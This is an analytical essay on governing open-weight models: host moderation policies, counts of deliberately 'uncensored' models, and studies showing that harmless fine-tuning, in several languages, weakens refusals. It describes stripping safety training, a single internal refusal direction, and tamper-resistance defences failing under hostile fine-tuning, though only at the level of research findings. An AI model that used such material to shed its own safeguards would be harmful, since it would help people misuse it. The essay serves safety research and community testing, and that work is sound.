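Penalties seem arbitrary if they depend on which moderator is on duty. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) measured how often moderators disagreed, using 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

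This is one in seven actions, although Alipour and colleagues describe it as one in seven cases. Each disputed case involves at least two actions, so the 578,251 actions came from at most about 289,000 disputed cases. The logs cover about 3.7 million comments, so at most 8% of cases were disputed. The communities were also unusual because they had volunteered to publish their logs and most were political.

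Much of the disagreement was between people and crude software. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time. One filter, meant to catch discussion of transgender people, removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". Humans then restored many such comments. It's unclear what share of disputes followed this pattern, because the study reports in one place that 46% involved a bot and in another that 87% began with a bot and ended with a human.

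Disputes between human moderators are more relevant to value skews. Rules about format or links caused few disputes, but trolling, harassment and organised raids from other communities caused more because moderators had to guess what someone intended. Alipour and colleagues found that moderators who reversed a decision had served an average of 51 days longer than those who made it, and concluded that experts were correcting novices. That is a small difference, given that moderators in Weld and colleagues' data typically served for more than four years.

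Six language models also predicted the final decisions. The best scored 0.61 on cases humans had settled without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5. A stronger model might do better, but if the outcome depended partly on which moderator looked last, the text may contain little that predicts it.

A project that reviews answers about religion and the family should expect more disputes than a forum that removes spam. It could have two people review a random tenth of the examples without seeing each other's decisions. If the reviewers disagree far more about marriage than about politeness, the guideline on marriage needs work, and it would be unfair to punish contributors for breaking it.

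### What changes when people can download the model

These methods rely on a shared space, conduct that others can see, actions that moderators can undo, and the power to exclude. The table compares a forum or dataset with published weights.

| Enforcement needs | In the forum or dataset | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A shared space | Everyone uses the same pages | Each person runs a separate copy |
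| Visible conduct | Moderators can read contributions | Prompts and further training are private unless someone publishes a result |
| Reversible actions | Moderators can delete or restore an example | The community can release a new version but cannot change existing copies |
| Power to exclude | A ban stops someone from contributing | A banned person still has the model |

Reversibility already weakens during training, because undoing the effect of a banned member's examples means training the model again without them.

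A community can keep all four if it runs the model on its own server and lets people use it through a website. It can then see abuse, change the model for everyone at once and close accounts. But it has to pay for the server, and its users have to trust it with their conversations. It also gives up much of what makes open weights attractive, including members' right to leave with a copy if a small group takes over. Projects that publish their weights have to rely on someone else for enforcement, usually the company whose website hosts the files.

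### How two hosts came to have rules

Model hosts wrote their rules late and mostly in response to trouble, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), which covers events up to late 2023. In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who later founded OpenAssistant, fine-tuned a model on posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan forum and put it on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no policy on such models. Its chief executive first proposed leaving the model up with more warnings and removing the button that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff later blocked access completely.

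Models are hard to moderate because, as one user protested, "a model is a tool". A host can judge a hateful post by reading it, but a hateful model might also help someone build a hate-speech detector. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds for a host to act: what the maker intended, what people have done with the model, and what they could do with it. Intention is the easiest to judge because the maker's description often reveals it, but for the same reason makers can easily hide it. Judging by what people could do would give hosts grounds to act against almost any capable model.

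Hugging Face's 2023 policy mixed these grounds. Among much else, it restricted content that promotes discrimination, content that harasses, and content published without the consent of the people it represents. The rule on discrimination could affect communities that correct value skews. If a project trains a model to answer as the people of some country do, and most of them disapprove of homosexuality, the host might reasonably conclude that the model breaks its rules. Such a project should ask the host before starting the work.

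Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation and terms of service that its staff had copied from elsewhere. In 2023, it prohibited sexual or suggestive images of real people. Software screened uploaded images, and a human checked new images from any model whose maker had marked it as depicting a real person. Makers could avoid the human check by leaving the mark off. Once removals began, they prompted people to make more copies of the models. One user described "going through my liked models and downloading all the celebrities" in case they disappeared.

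Hosts also sometimes remove material they should have kept. In 2020, GitHub, which hosts software code, removed a popular program for downloading videos after a complaint from the music industry. It restored the program when its lawyers concluded that the complaint was wrong, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar complaints. A volunteer project whose model is suddenly removed would need similar help, because it is unlikely to have a lawyer.

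### Models of real people

Nobody seems to have tested how hosts enforce rules about political or religious values. The best evidence on enforcement against variants instead concerns image models fine-tuned to depict a particular person, usually without their consent. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one of these models, but one had uploaded 975.

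Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image models, drawn from both hosts. The next table compares the hosts' rules in December 2024 with the researchers' findings.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on models of real people | Banned without the person's explicit consent | Not clearly banned, provided the images on the site were not suggestive |
| Depicting a real person | 197 of 5,158 models (4%) | 1,884 of 10,191 models (18%) |

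Of these models, 96% depicted women. None of the 197 that the researchers examined on Hugging Face mentioned consent, so all of them probably broke the platform's rule on consent.

The stricter rule may not be the reason for the lower share. Civitai specialises in images and encourages people to share models of characters and celebrities, so it would probably have more models of real people under any rule. The samples also differ, because the one from Civitai included only adapters, the form that most models of real people take.

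Civitai had the means to find these models. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected records of over 230,000 models from the site, including 221,304 adapters. About 15% of the adapters, or about 33,000, were designed to imitate a particular person. That is close to the number tagged "Celebrity", so the site's own records contained a marker for such models. Civitai enforced some other rules much more firmly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic depictions of children, though a search of public descriptions would miss a disguised model, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse imagery. The contrast suggests that the host's willingness to act mattered as well as its technical ability.

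In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. The news site 404 Media reported that summer that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's written rules already prohibited these models, but it relied mainly on users to report violations, and a model with an uninformative name attracts few reports.

Still, 5,000 is only about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Some of the rest may be on other sites or on people's own computers, but a stranger can no longer find them by browsing a category on a popular website. The ban probably made these models harder to get, though it could not eliminate them. Both hosts have rewritten their rules several times since 2022, so a community should check the current text before relying on either host's rules.

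### Counting models without safety training

Some people deliberately remove a model's safety training and publish the result. Two research teams have tried to count these models on Hugging Face, but their totals differ because they used different definitions.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, of which 8,647 were compressed copies. They counted any model without proper safeguards, including some early base models that never had safety training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers only models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately changed. Its headline figure of 3,471 includes only originals, and it reports another 8,164 compressed copies separately.

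| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Models that never had safety training | Included | Excluded |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 744 | 547 |
| Everything else | 2,207 | 3,471 originals and 178 datasets |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,360 |

Within its own data, 10a Labs found rapid growth, from about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, when new software made the work much easier. The number did not fall from 11,598 to 3,471 in a year. The similar totals don't show that it stayed level either, because the periods and search terms differ.

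Neither team could run thousands of models, so both inferred most of the labels from what publishers had written. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' descriptions and lineage, such as the model or dataset each came from. In tests on models with known labels, 98.9% of those it labelled uncensored really were. But these were easy cases, because half were models advertised as uncensored by their makers or in a directory, and the other half came mainly from established organisations that described their safety training. The classifier also mislabelled one of Meta's safety-trained models as uncensored, apparently because the description included a warning that its outputs were unpredictable.

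Lin and colleagues then sent 55 harmful requests to a small sample of models. Those labelled uncensored responded without a recognised refusal phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the others, so "uncensored" is a matter of degree. 10a Labs used a single language model to sort its search results in one pass and didn't check a sample by hand, so its labelling error rate is unknown.

A community could end up on such a list by accident. Some models refuse to discuss homosexuality or abortion, so volunteers who want a model to express any view on these subjects have to weaken those refusals. If they described the result as "less censored", either team's method might count it alongside models made for fraud. The models on these lists also have mixed uses. 10a Labs classified a quarter of 1,643 applications built on them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues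 used a narrower definition and classified 14 of the 229 they manually reviewed as malicious.

Lin and colleagues also report that Hugging Face had flagged just 16.5% of the models they found, or 1,916, as breaking its content policy. But the flag is only a warning that a model is not for all audiences. Publishers can add it themselves, and the flagged models stayed online. The data also leave out any model that Hugging Face had deleted before the researchers looked, so the 16.5% doesn't measure what share of violations the host acts on. Removing safety training may not even have been a violation, since the list of restricted content that Gorwa and Veale reproduce from 2023 does not mention it.

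### Why deleting a repository does not recall a model

Deleting a repository only stops new downloads from that page. A downloaded model runs without a connection to its publisher, so the publisher cannot disable copies that people already have.

Other copies often remain online, including compressed ones that other people have uploaded under their own accounts. Some are on different websites, where neither the publisher nor the first host has any authority. Lin and colleagues found a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of five other platforms.

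GitHub had a similar experience with an older program. In 2019, after a public outcry, a developer withdrew an app that generated fake nude pictures of women. Others reconstructed it and posted it on GitHub. GitHub removed those versions, but Gorwa and Veale still found several imitations there in late 2023.

10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 copies per original (8,164 divided by 3,471). This doesn't mean that a typical model has two or three copies, because one publisher's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of them, or more than nine each. The rest average fewer than two. Some originals probably have no copies, and deleting one of those soon after it appears could be quite effective. Some copies may also come from models published before 2024, which the count of originals leaves out.

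All of this also applies to mistakes by well-meaning communities. Suppose a project discovers that its latest version gives dangerous advice to people leaving abusive marriages. It can replace that version within a day, but compressed copies of the bad one may circulate for years under other names. The project should put a version number in the model's name, keep a public list of versions that people should stop using, and tell the owners of any copies it can find. It should also publish its own compressed versions from the start. Most people who want a smaller file would then not need a stranger's copy, and the project could replace its own.

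### Repackagers as a point of control

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of these models, 61% of whom had published only one. There were about as many repackagers, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs therefore calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply, where action by a host would affect the most models.

The same is true of open models overall. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models received over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. Ease of use seems to matter a great deal. According to 10a Labs, developers began building many more applications on uncensored models in mid-2025, months before the surge in new originals. The rise in applications coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install a compressed model with one command, and 43% of the applications referred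 to that service.

A host could use this concentration without banning anyone. It could require large repackagers to copy the original model's warnings and licence, link to the exact version they used, and remove or label their copies when the publisher withdraws the original. Software does much of the repackaging, and the same software could check a list of withdrawn versions every night. The largest of the three accounts already takes public requests to convert models and could take withdrawal requests the same way.

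If all three accounts stopped, about 3,900 of the compressed copies would remain, and a determined person needs only one. Since repackaging is largely automatic, somebody else could take over the work fairly quickly, perhaps on a site with no rules. The 52% is also a share of copies, not downloads, so it may overstate or understate the accounts' influence.

One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that these persist elsewhere, but gives no figures. Researchers could learn a lot by tracing the copies to see how many are still easy to find.

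A sweeping ban would also do damage. One of the three accounts had converted more than 26,000 models, only 364 of them in this category, and closing it would have removed thousands of harmless files that people with cheap computers depend on. Some of those people are the volunteers and users that projects like Aya hope to reach. There is a much stronger case for passing on withdrawals and warnings, which would help honest communities correct their mistakes even if dishonest ones ignored them.

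### Restrictions in licences

A community can also release its model under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Hugging Face has promoted a family of these licences called OpenRAIL. Gorwa and Veale cite a count in which the share of the site's model repositories using OpenRAIL licences rose from 0.5% to almost 10% between September 2022 and January 2023. But in the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined, those with an acceptable-use policy received only about 10% of downloads in 2025, while those with no documented licence received 31%.

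Publishers can require people to accept the terms and share their contact details before downloading a model, which makes it harder to claim later that they didn't know the terms. But someone who accepts the terms can upload a copy without that step or under a different licence.

There is little sign that many publishers enforce their licence terms. Lin and colleagues identified 98 open-weight models behind 52 web applications that offered uncensored chat or role-play. The licences of 25 of these models prohibited commercial use, but almost half of the applications used such a model. These businesses are hardly typical, but a licence is meant to restrain people who would otherwise ignore the publisher's wishes. Suing one of them would require money, an identifiable defendant, and clarity about who owns a model that hundreds of volunteers helped to make.

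A host can enforce a licence without going to court. Hugging Face's policy, for example, lets it restrict content that violates a licence. In the best-known case, in 2023, it removed a model that could make China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". The company at first concealed who had complained and later attributed the request to the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were involved. In 2021, a Chinese industry body made a similar demand of GitHub under Chinese law, but GitHub apparently left many of the targeted programs accessible in Europe.

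A community that wants a model to reflect its members' views on faith or government could easily break such a clause. Before it begins, it should read the licence of every model, dataset and program it builds on, because a complaint from any of their owners might get its work removed.

A community would do better to use its licence to require anyone who changes the model to rename the result and state which version they started from, rather than to set broad conditions about harm or misuse that the host's staff would have to interpret. A host can check both requirements in a minute by looking at the model's page. People could still reintroduce the old skew, but if they did so under the community's name, the host would have a simple reason to act.

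## Safety of models after community fine-tuning

People who publish "uncensored" models usually remove the safety training on purpose, but a community can also undo it by accident. Volunteers who teach a model to answer farming questions in Hindi might also make it more willing to help with fraud, even though nothing in their dataset mentions crime.

This can happen because a model's refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of its behaviour. If every example in a dataset pairs a question with a helpful answer, nothing in the training rewards a refusal, so refusals can weaken. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while it learns a new one. It reports that two 7-billion-parameter models complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, labelling the sentiment of short texts, or computer code.

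Careful data moderation does not prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety. Moderators can remove toxic examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can also weaken safety, and content filters are not designed to remove those.

### Harmless data in nine languages

The most useful evidence for language communities comes from *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers started with 1,000 English questions and answers written by a Gemini model and checked that none concerned safety. They then had Gemini translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to fine-tune six instruction-tuned models, two each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, on one language at a time. The models had between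 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples) and two training lengths. With 27 extra runs and the six original models, they had 357 models in total. They gave each model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which has ten on each of 44 topics, and used another language model to judge whether the tested model complied. They also tested models in the language of their fine-tuning, using translated requests that native speakers had corrected, but they did not measure fairness.

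The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues chose Hindi and Portuguese for closer study because these languages had the largest effects on the small Gemma model, so the figures show bad cases rather than typical ones.

| Model | Language of fine-tuning | Requests in English | Requests in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
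| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
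| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless material made Gemma much more likely to help with harmful requests and Qwen much less likely. But Qwen also complied with fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, so its result is probably not a safety improvement and may reflect a general decline in the model's performance.

Llama's Hindi result should worry a community most. Volunteers who tested that model only in Hindi would have concluded that it had become safer, even though it now complied with half of the harmful requests in English instead of a third. By contrast, fine-tuning the larger Gemma model in other languages generally lowered its harmful compliance in English, but the Portuguese version complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original had. A community therefore has to test its model in both English and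 the language used for fine-tuning.

The larger models mostly changed less. All versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model became more compliant in English, but only those tuned in English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish became more compliant in the language they were tuned in. In a smaller test with 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, Llama again became more compliant in English, while the Qwen models became less compliant.

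Hawkins and colleagues conclude that other languages usually amplify the effect of fine-tuning in English. Their ratios support this, but partly because compliance in the other languages started lower. For the small Gemma model, Hindi fine-tuning multiplied compliance with Hindi requests by 2.5, while English fine-tuning multiplied compliance with English requests by 2.2. The Hindi increase was smaller in percentage points (25, compared with 35 for English).

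Underserved languages also show little sign of faring worse. For two of the six small models, compliance rose more in languages with a large online presence, and for the other four there was no significant relationship. Irish, the least-resourced language in the study, often had low scores, but 17% of its sampled training translations were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

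A community has few shortcuts for checking whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe. Changes in general knowledge did not reliably track changes in safety, so a variant can do well at its intended job and still have become more dangerous. The size of the internal change did not reliably track safety either. English fine-tuning produced the largest internal change in most of the models, but often the smallest change in harmful compliance. Weaker training updates reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The small Gemma model tuned this way in Hindi still went from 30.2% to 44.8% harmful compliance in English.

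All of this data consisted of general questions that a chatbot had written in English. Answers about marriage or religion written by Hindi speakers could have a larger or smaller effect, and we cannot tell which from this study.

### Popular methods on larger models

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (November 2025) examined the settings of almost 50,000 adapters on Hugging Face, then chose three other low-compute fine-tuning methods to compare with LoRA in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. IA3, like LoRA, trains a small adapter inside the model. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning instead train a set of numbers that the model receives along with the user's text.

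They applied these methods to four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two of the most popular conversation datasets on the site. They excluded variants that failed to run or could barely hold a conversation, which left 235 variants. To test safety, they sent each variant 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and used a language model trained for moderation to count the safe replies. To test fairness, they used 15,876 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social stereotype. Some of these questions describe two people and ask which is bad at something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer to these is "unknown", and choosing either person suggests a prejudice.

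| Starting model | Safe replies before | Safety after fine-tuning | Fairness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | Little change | Less accurate, sometimes by 30 points or more |
| Gemma 7B | 92% | Worse in all 11 categories | Less accurate |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | Slightly better on average | No clear overall change |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | Better or much worse, depending on the method | Less accurate |

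On average, safety fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA3 tended to improve it slightly, while P-tuning made it worse in all 11 categories. Fairness declined more consistently, although IA3 preserved it best. Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality.

The overall average gives the four methods similar weight, but LoRA accounts for 96% of the adapters that Taraghi and colleagues counted, and the two prompt-based methods for about 2%. A typical adapter on the site is therefore more likely to resemble the study's better results. Taraghi and colleagues also note that scores fell most in some of the safest categories, but three of the four models started with a perfect score on child abuse content, so fine-tuning could not raise it. Each category has just 30 requests, so a single changed reply moves its score by 3.3 points.

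LoRA looked safer here than in the multilingual study, possibly because these models were larger or because a chatbot with its own safety training had written many of the example answers. But LoRA does not guarantee safety even in larger models. When Taraghi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 models trained on coding examples, average safety fell significantly, although the two adapter methods again did better than the prompt-based ones. *DataRx* (2026) also found a substantial loss of safety in Mistral at a low learning rate, which limits how much each training step changes the model.

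The fairness test covers nine categories, including nationality and religion but not caste, so an Indian project would have to write its own questions about caste.

### Twelve published models

Models that researchers fine-tune themselves may not resemble the ones people share. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) tested models from Hugging Face that descend from Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, comparing each with the official instruction-tuned model from its family. The fifteen public tests covered harmful requests, requests for help with cyberattacks, harmless requests that a model should answer, and general knowledge and reasoning, but not fairness. Three language models classified the replies by vote.

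In the table, a negative number means the model did worse than the official one, in points out of 100. For harmless requests, "worse" means the model refused more of them.

| Published model | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, before instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
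| Instruct-v2-FC (Llama) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP Agent (Llama) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC (Llama) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
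| DynaGuard (Qwen) | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Nine of the 12 models did worse on harmful requests, but the first row should not count as evidence about fine-tuning because it is Meta's original model, which never had the instruction training that the others started from. Han and Takahashi include it in their average for the Llama family. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1 on harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyberattacks.

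A high safety score can also be misleading. The last model's safety score on harmful requests rose by 18.5 points, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. It may have become cautious about everything, or the judges may have mistaken its unusual output for refusals, since its makers had trained it to call software functions.

A loss of two or three points is even weaker evidence that a variant is less safe. The "abliterated" variant, whose refusals someone had deliberately suppressed, scored only 1.9 points below the official model, and all three judges gave the same verdict on just 22% of replies across the study.

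The sample cannot show how common unsafe variants are, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The effects were milder in larger models. On average, four descendants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.4 points better on harmful requests than the official version, and four descendants of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2.3 points worse.

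Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety evaluation of an open-weight model does not transfer to its descendants. The results above support a weaker claim. Many descendants stayed within about six points of the official model on harmful requests, so the official model's evaluation was still of some use. But a descendant's purpose did not reliably predict how much its score would change, since one of the two coding models lost 3.1 points and the other lost 13.5.

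### The same recipe with a different result

A community that retests its model after fine-tuning can still draw the wrong conclusion about its safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and Mistral-7B on two general datasets with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated every run with five random seeds and tested the models on the same 440 harmful requests as the multilingual study.

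In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of the requests after training with one seed and 82% with another. The data and settings were identical, so the difference of about 40 replies came from chance. Repeating the test on one unchanged model also gave different scores. When asked to insult Asian students, the same model rebuked the user one time and wrote xenophobic abuse another time.

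Suppose a project compares two training recipes by running each five times. If scores vary as much as they did in that extreme case, the two averages would have to differ by about five or six points before the project could be reasonably confident that one recipe was safer. A single run of each would provide very little evidence. Repeating runs need not take long, since five like the one for Bielik would take a little over an hour. If the project publishes the model from the best-scoring run, it should test that model again, because the best of five noisy scores is probably partly luck.

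Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rose after fine-tuning in every combination of model and dataset, regardless of the seed. They describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to versions released without instruction training. If they used those versions, some of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than from fine-tuning eroding their safety.

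The same doubt applies to another of their experiments. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it complied with harmful requests much less often than when they trained it on human-written answers. They infer that the new content causes the damage, not the fine-tuning process itself. But a model without instruction training would learn little from its own answers about how to follow instructions.

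They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmful compliance fell. OpenAI may have added safety measures during or after the training, so this result does not show that closed models withstand fine-tuning better. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a community has to compare its variant with the exact model it started from, under the same conditions. A comparison between an open variant and a closed chatbot also reflects differences in how their developers trained them and any filters the company puts around the model it hosts.

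### When the refusal is the skew

A community might reply that some of the lost refusals were part of the problem. If volunteers deliberately reduce refusals like those Nguyen and Ahmad encountered on homosexuality and abortion, a test that counts every refusal as safe will rate the model as less safe when they succeed.

There is good evidence that safety training causes some of these refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, later revised to include models from 2026) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused to answer these 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for benign questions such as how important family is. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, had the largest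 gap, at 37.6 points.

The OLMo family of models has public versions from several stages of training. Across three of these stages, the 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, but the answers it did give did not move further from public opinion.

Zahraei and colleagues claim that models often withhold answers that are better than the ones they give. When a model refused a survey question, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the national average, these hidden answers scored 0.718 and the openly given ones 0.690. This small difference may come from the questions. Models refused questions about homosexuality especially often, and opinion on that subject is so one-sided in much of the region that it may be easier to predict. The average difference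 did not hold up on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions.

Sorting the 29 questions into three groups is more useful to a community. On 11, models refused often but were fairly accurate when they answered. On nine, mostly about gender equality, they answered readily but inaccurately. The remaining nine needed no correction. Reducing refusals could help only with the first group, and the second needs better data. When asked how an average person in the country would respond, models answered some of the questions they had refused, so a community should try that prompt before it trains anything.

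None of this justifies refusing fewer dangerous requests. Bomb-making instructions are equally dangerous everywhere, whatever local surveys show. A question about whether homosexuality is justifiable is different, because people disagree about the answer and reporting their views gives nobody a weapon. Some requests are harder to classify. For example, a community may reasonably want a model to report how many people think a husband may beat his wife, but forbid it from advising a husband to do so.

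Common safety tests blur this distinction. SORRY-Bench includes ten requests to promote political beliefs alongside requests for help with terrorism. If a model began to answer all ten, its harmful compliance score would rise by 2.3 points even if nothing else changed. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for "political campaigning", almost certainly because of those ten requests.

The contested part of safety testing appears to be fairly small. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) looked for items whose harmfulness depends on the rater's cultural background. These made up about 10% of most of the datasets it examined, or about 3% under a stricter definition. A project could have its own members review those items without revisiting less contested ones, such as those about bombs.

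Community members may also want more refusals in some areas, since a model can be too cautious about one part of a culture and careless about another. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), models that could identify a local taboo still broke it when an English question raised the subject indirectly.

A community should keep separate scores for dangerous requests, contested questions and harmless requests, and decide before training which way each score should move. It should check the score for dangerous requests closely whenever it trains the model to answer contested questions. Zahraei and colleagues could move the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by adjusting a single pattern of internal activity. If refusals of dangerous requests depend on the same pattern, which seems likely, training against one kind of refusal could weaken the other.

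### Remedies and who can afford them

Almost any project can retest its variants. Hawkins and colleagues have published their harmful requests in all nine languages. At a minute per request, a native speaker could correct a machine translation into another language in a little over seven hours. Software can judge most of the replies, but volunteers should check a sample, especially in languages the software may handle badly. The volunteers should take turns, since exposure to toxic material is one cause of moderator burnout.

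No volunteer group can test the safety of every model derived from its own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because models differ in design and new ones appear continually. A host such as Hugging Face is much better placed than a community to build a system for this testing.

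A project can also try to protect safety during training. *DataRx* investigates mixing safety examples into the training data and proposes choosing those that teach what the model lacks. *Unforgotten Safety* adapts methods for teaching a model new material without losing the old. Anyone who can fine-tune a model could probably manage the first approach, although a small language community may have to write its own safety examples. The second needs a volunteer who is comfortable changing the training software.

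Repairs after fine-tuning can take even less computation. Han and Takahashi designed one called SDA, which uses the official model to find an internal direction associated with safe behaviour and then strengthens that direction in the variant. Finding the direction takes one or two minutes on one older graphics processor, and the resulting small adapter also works for other variants of the same model. The table compares SDA with two earlier repairs on the eight Llama models, in points gained or lost.

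| Repair | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

SDA had an advantage in this comparison because Han and Takahashi built it with prompts from the same 15 tests they used to score it, though not the same individual prompts. The other two repairs used their designers' own data. The gains are also uncertain because using one judge instead of three could turn an improvement in safety into a decline. Three of the eight models became worse overall, including Vikhr-Instruct, a Russian-language variant of the kind a language community might make.

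A repair that strengthens refusals in general might also bring back the refusals of contested questions that volunteers had worked to remove, and these four scores would not necessarily show this. A more targeted repair may suit a community that corrects values better. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes one called Soteria, which adjusts only the small parts of a model most responsible for harmful behaviour in each language. The paper reports consistent improvements for languages with large, medium and small amounts of data. A project with one experienced programmer could try either repair, provided it repeats all its tests afterwards.

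Volunteers cannot filter the pretraining data, because this has to happen before a developer trains the original model. Developers filter it so that the model never learns certain dangerous material and later fine-tuning has less to bring back. According to Casper and colleagues, one team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power of the training itself, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in some studies, but it seems to do little to reduce simpler tendencies such as toxicity or failure to refuse. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a document. Volunteers can start from a filtered model, but they should check how well it knows their language and culture, since content filters have biases of their own.

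Developers can also train a model to resist later tampering. Casper and colleagues found that under outside testing even the best of these defences had held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, although research teams often report that such defences survive thousands of hostile examples. The more durable defences tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Building them takes expertise and computing power that few volunteer projects have.

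These defences may still be worth having, even if they fail against attackers, because they could prevent a well-meaning community from removing a model's refusals by accident. An attacker keeps training until the refusals are gone, whereas volunteers with a thousand harmless examples stop when the model has learned their task. Developers could test a defence before release by fine-tuning a protected model on the harmless data that Hawkins and colleagues have published in nine languages.
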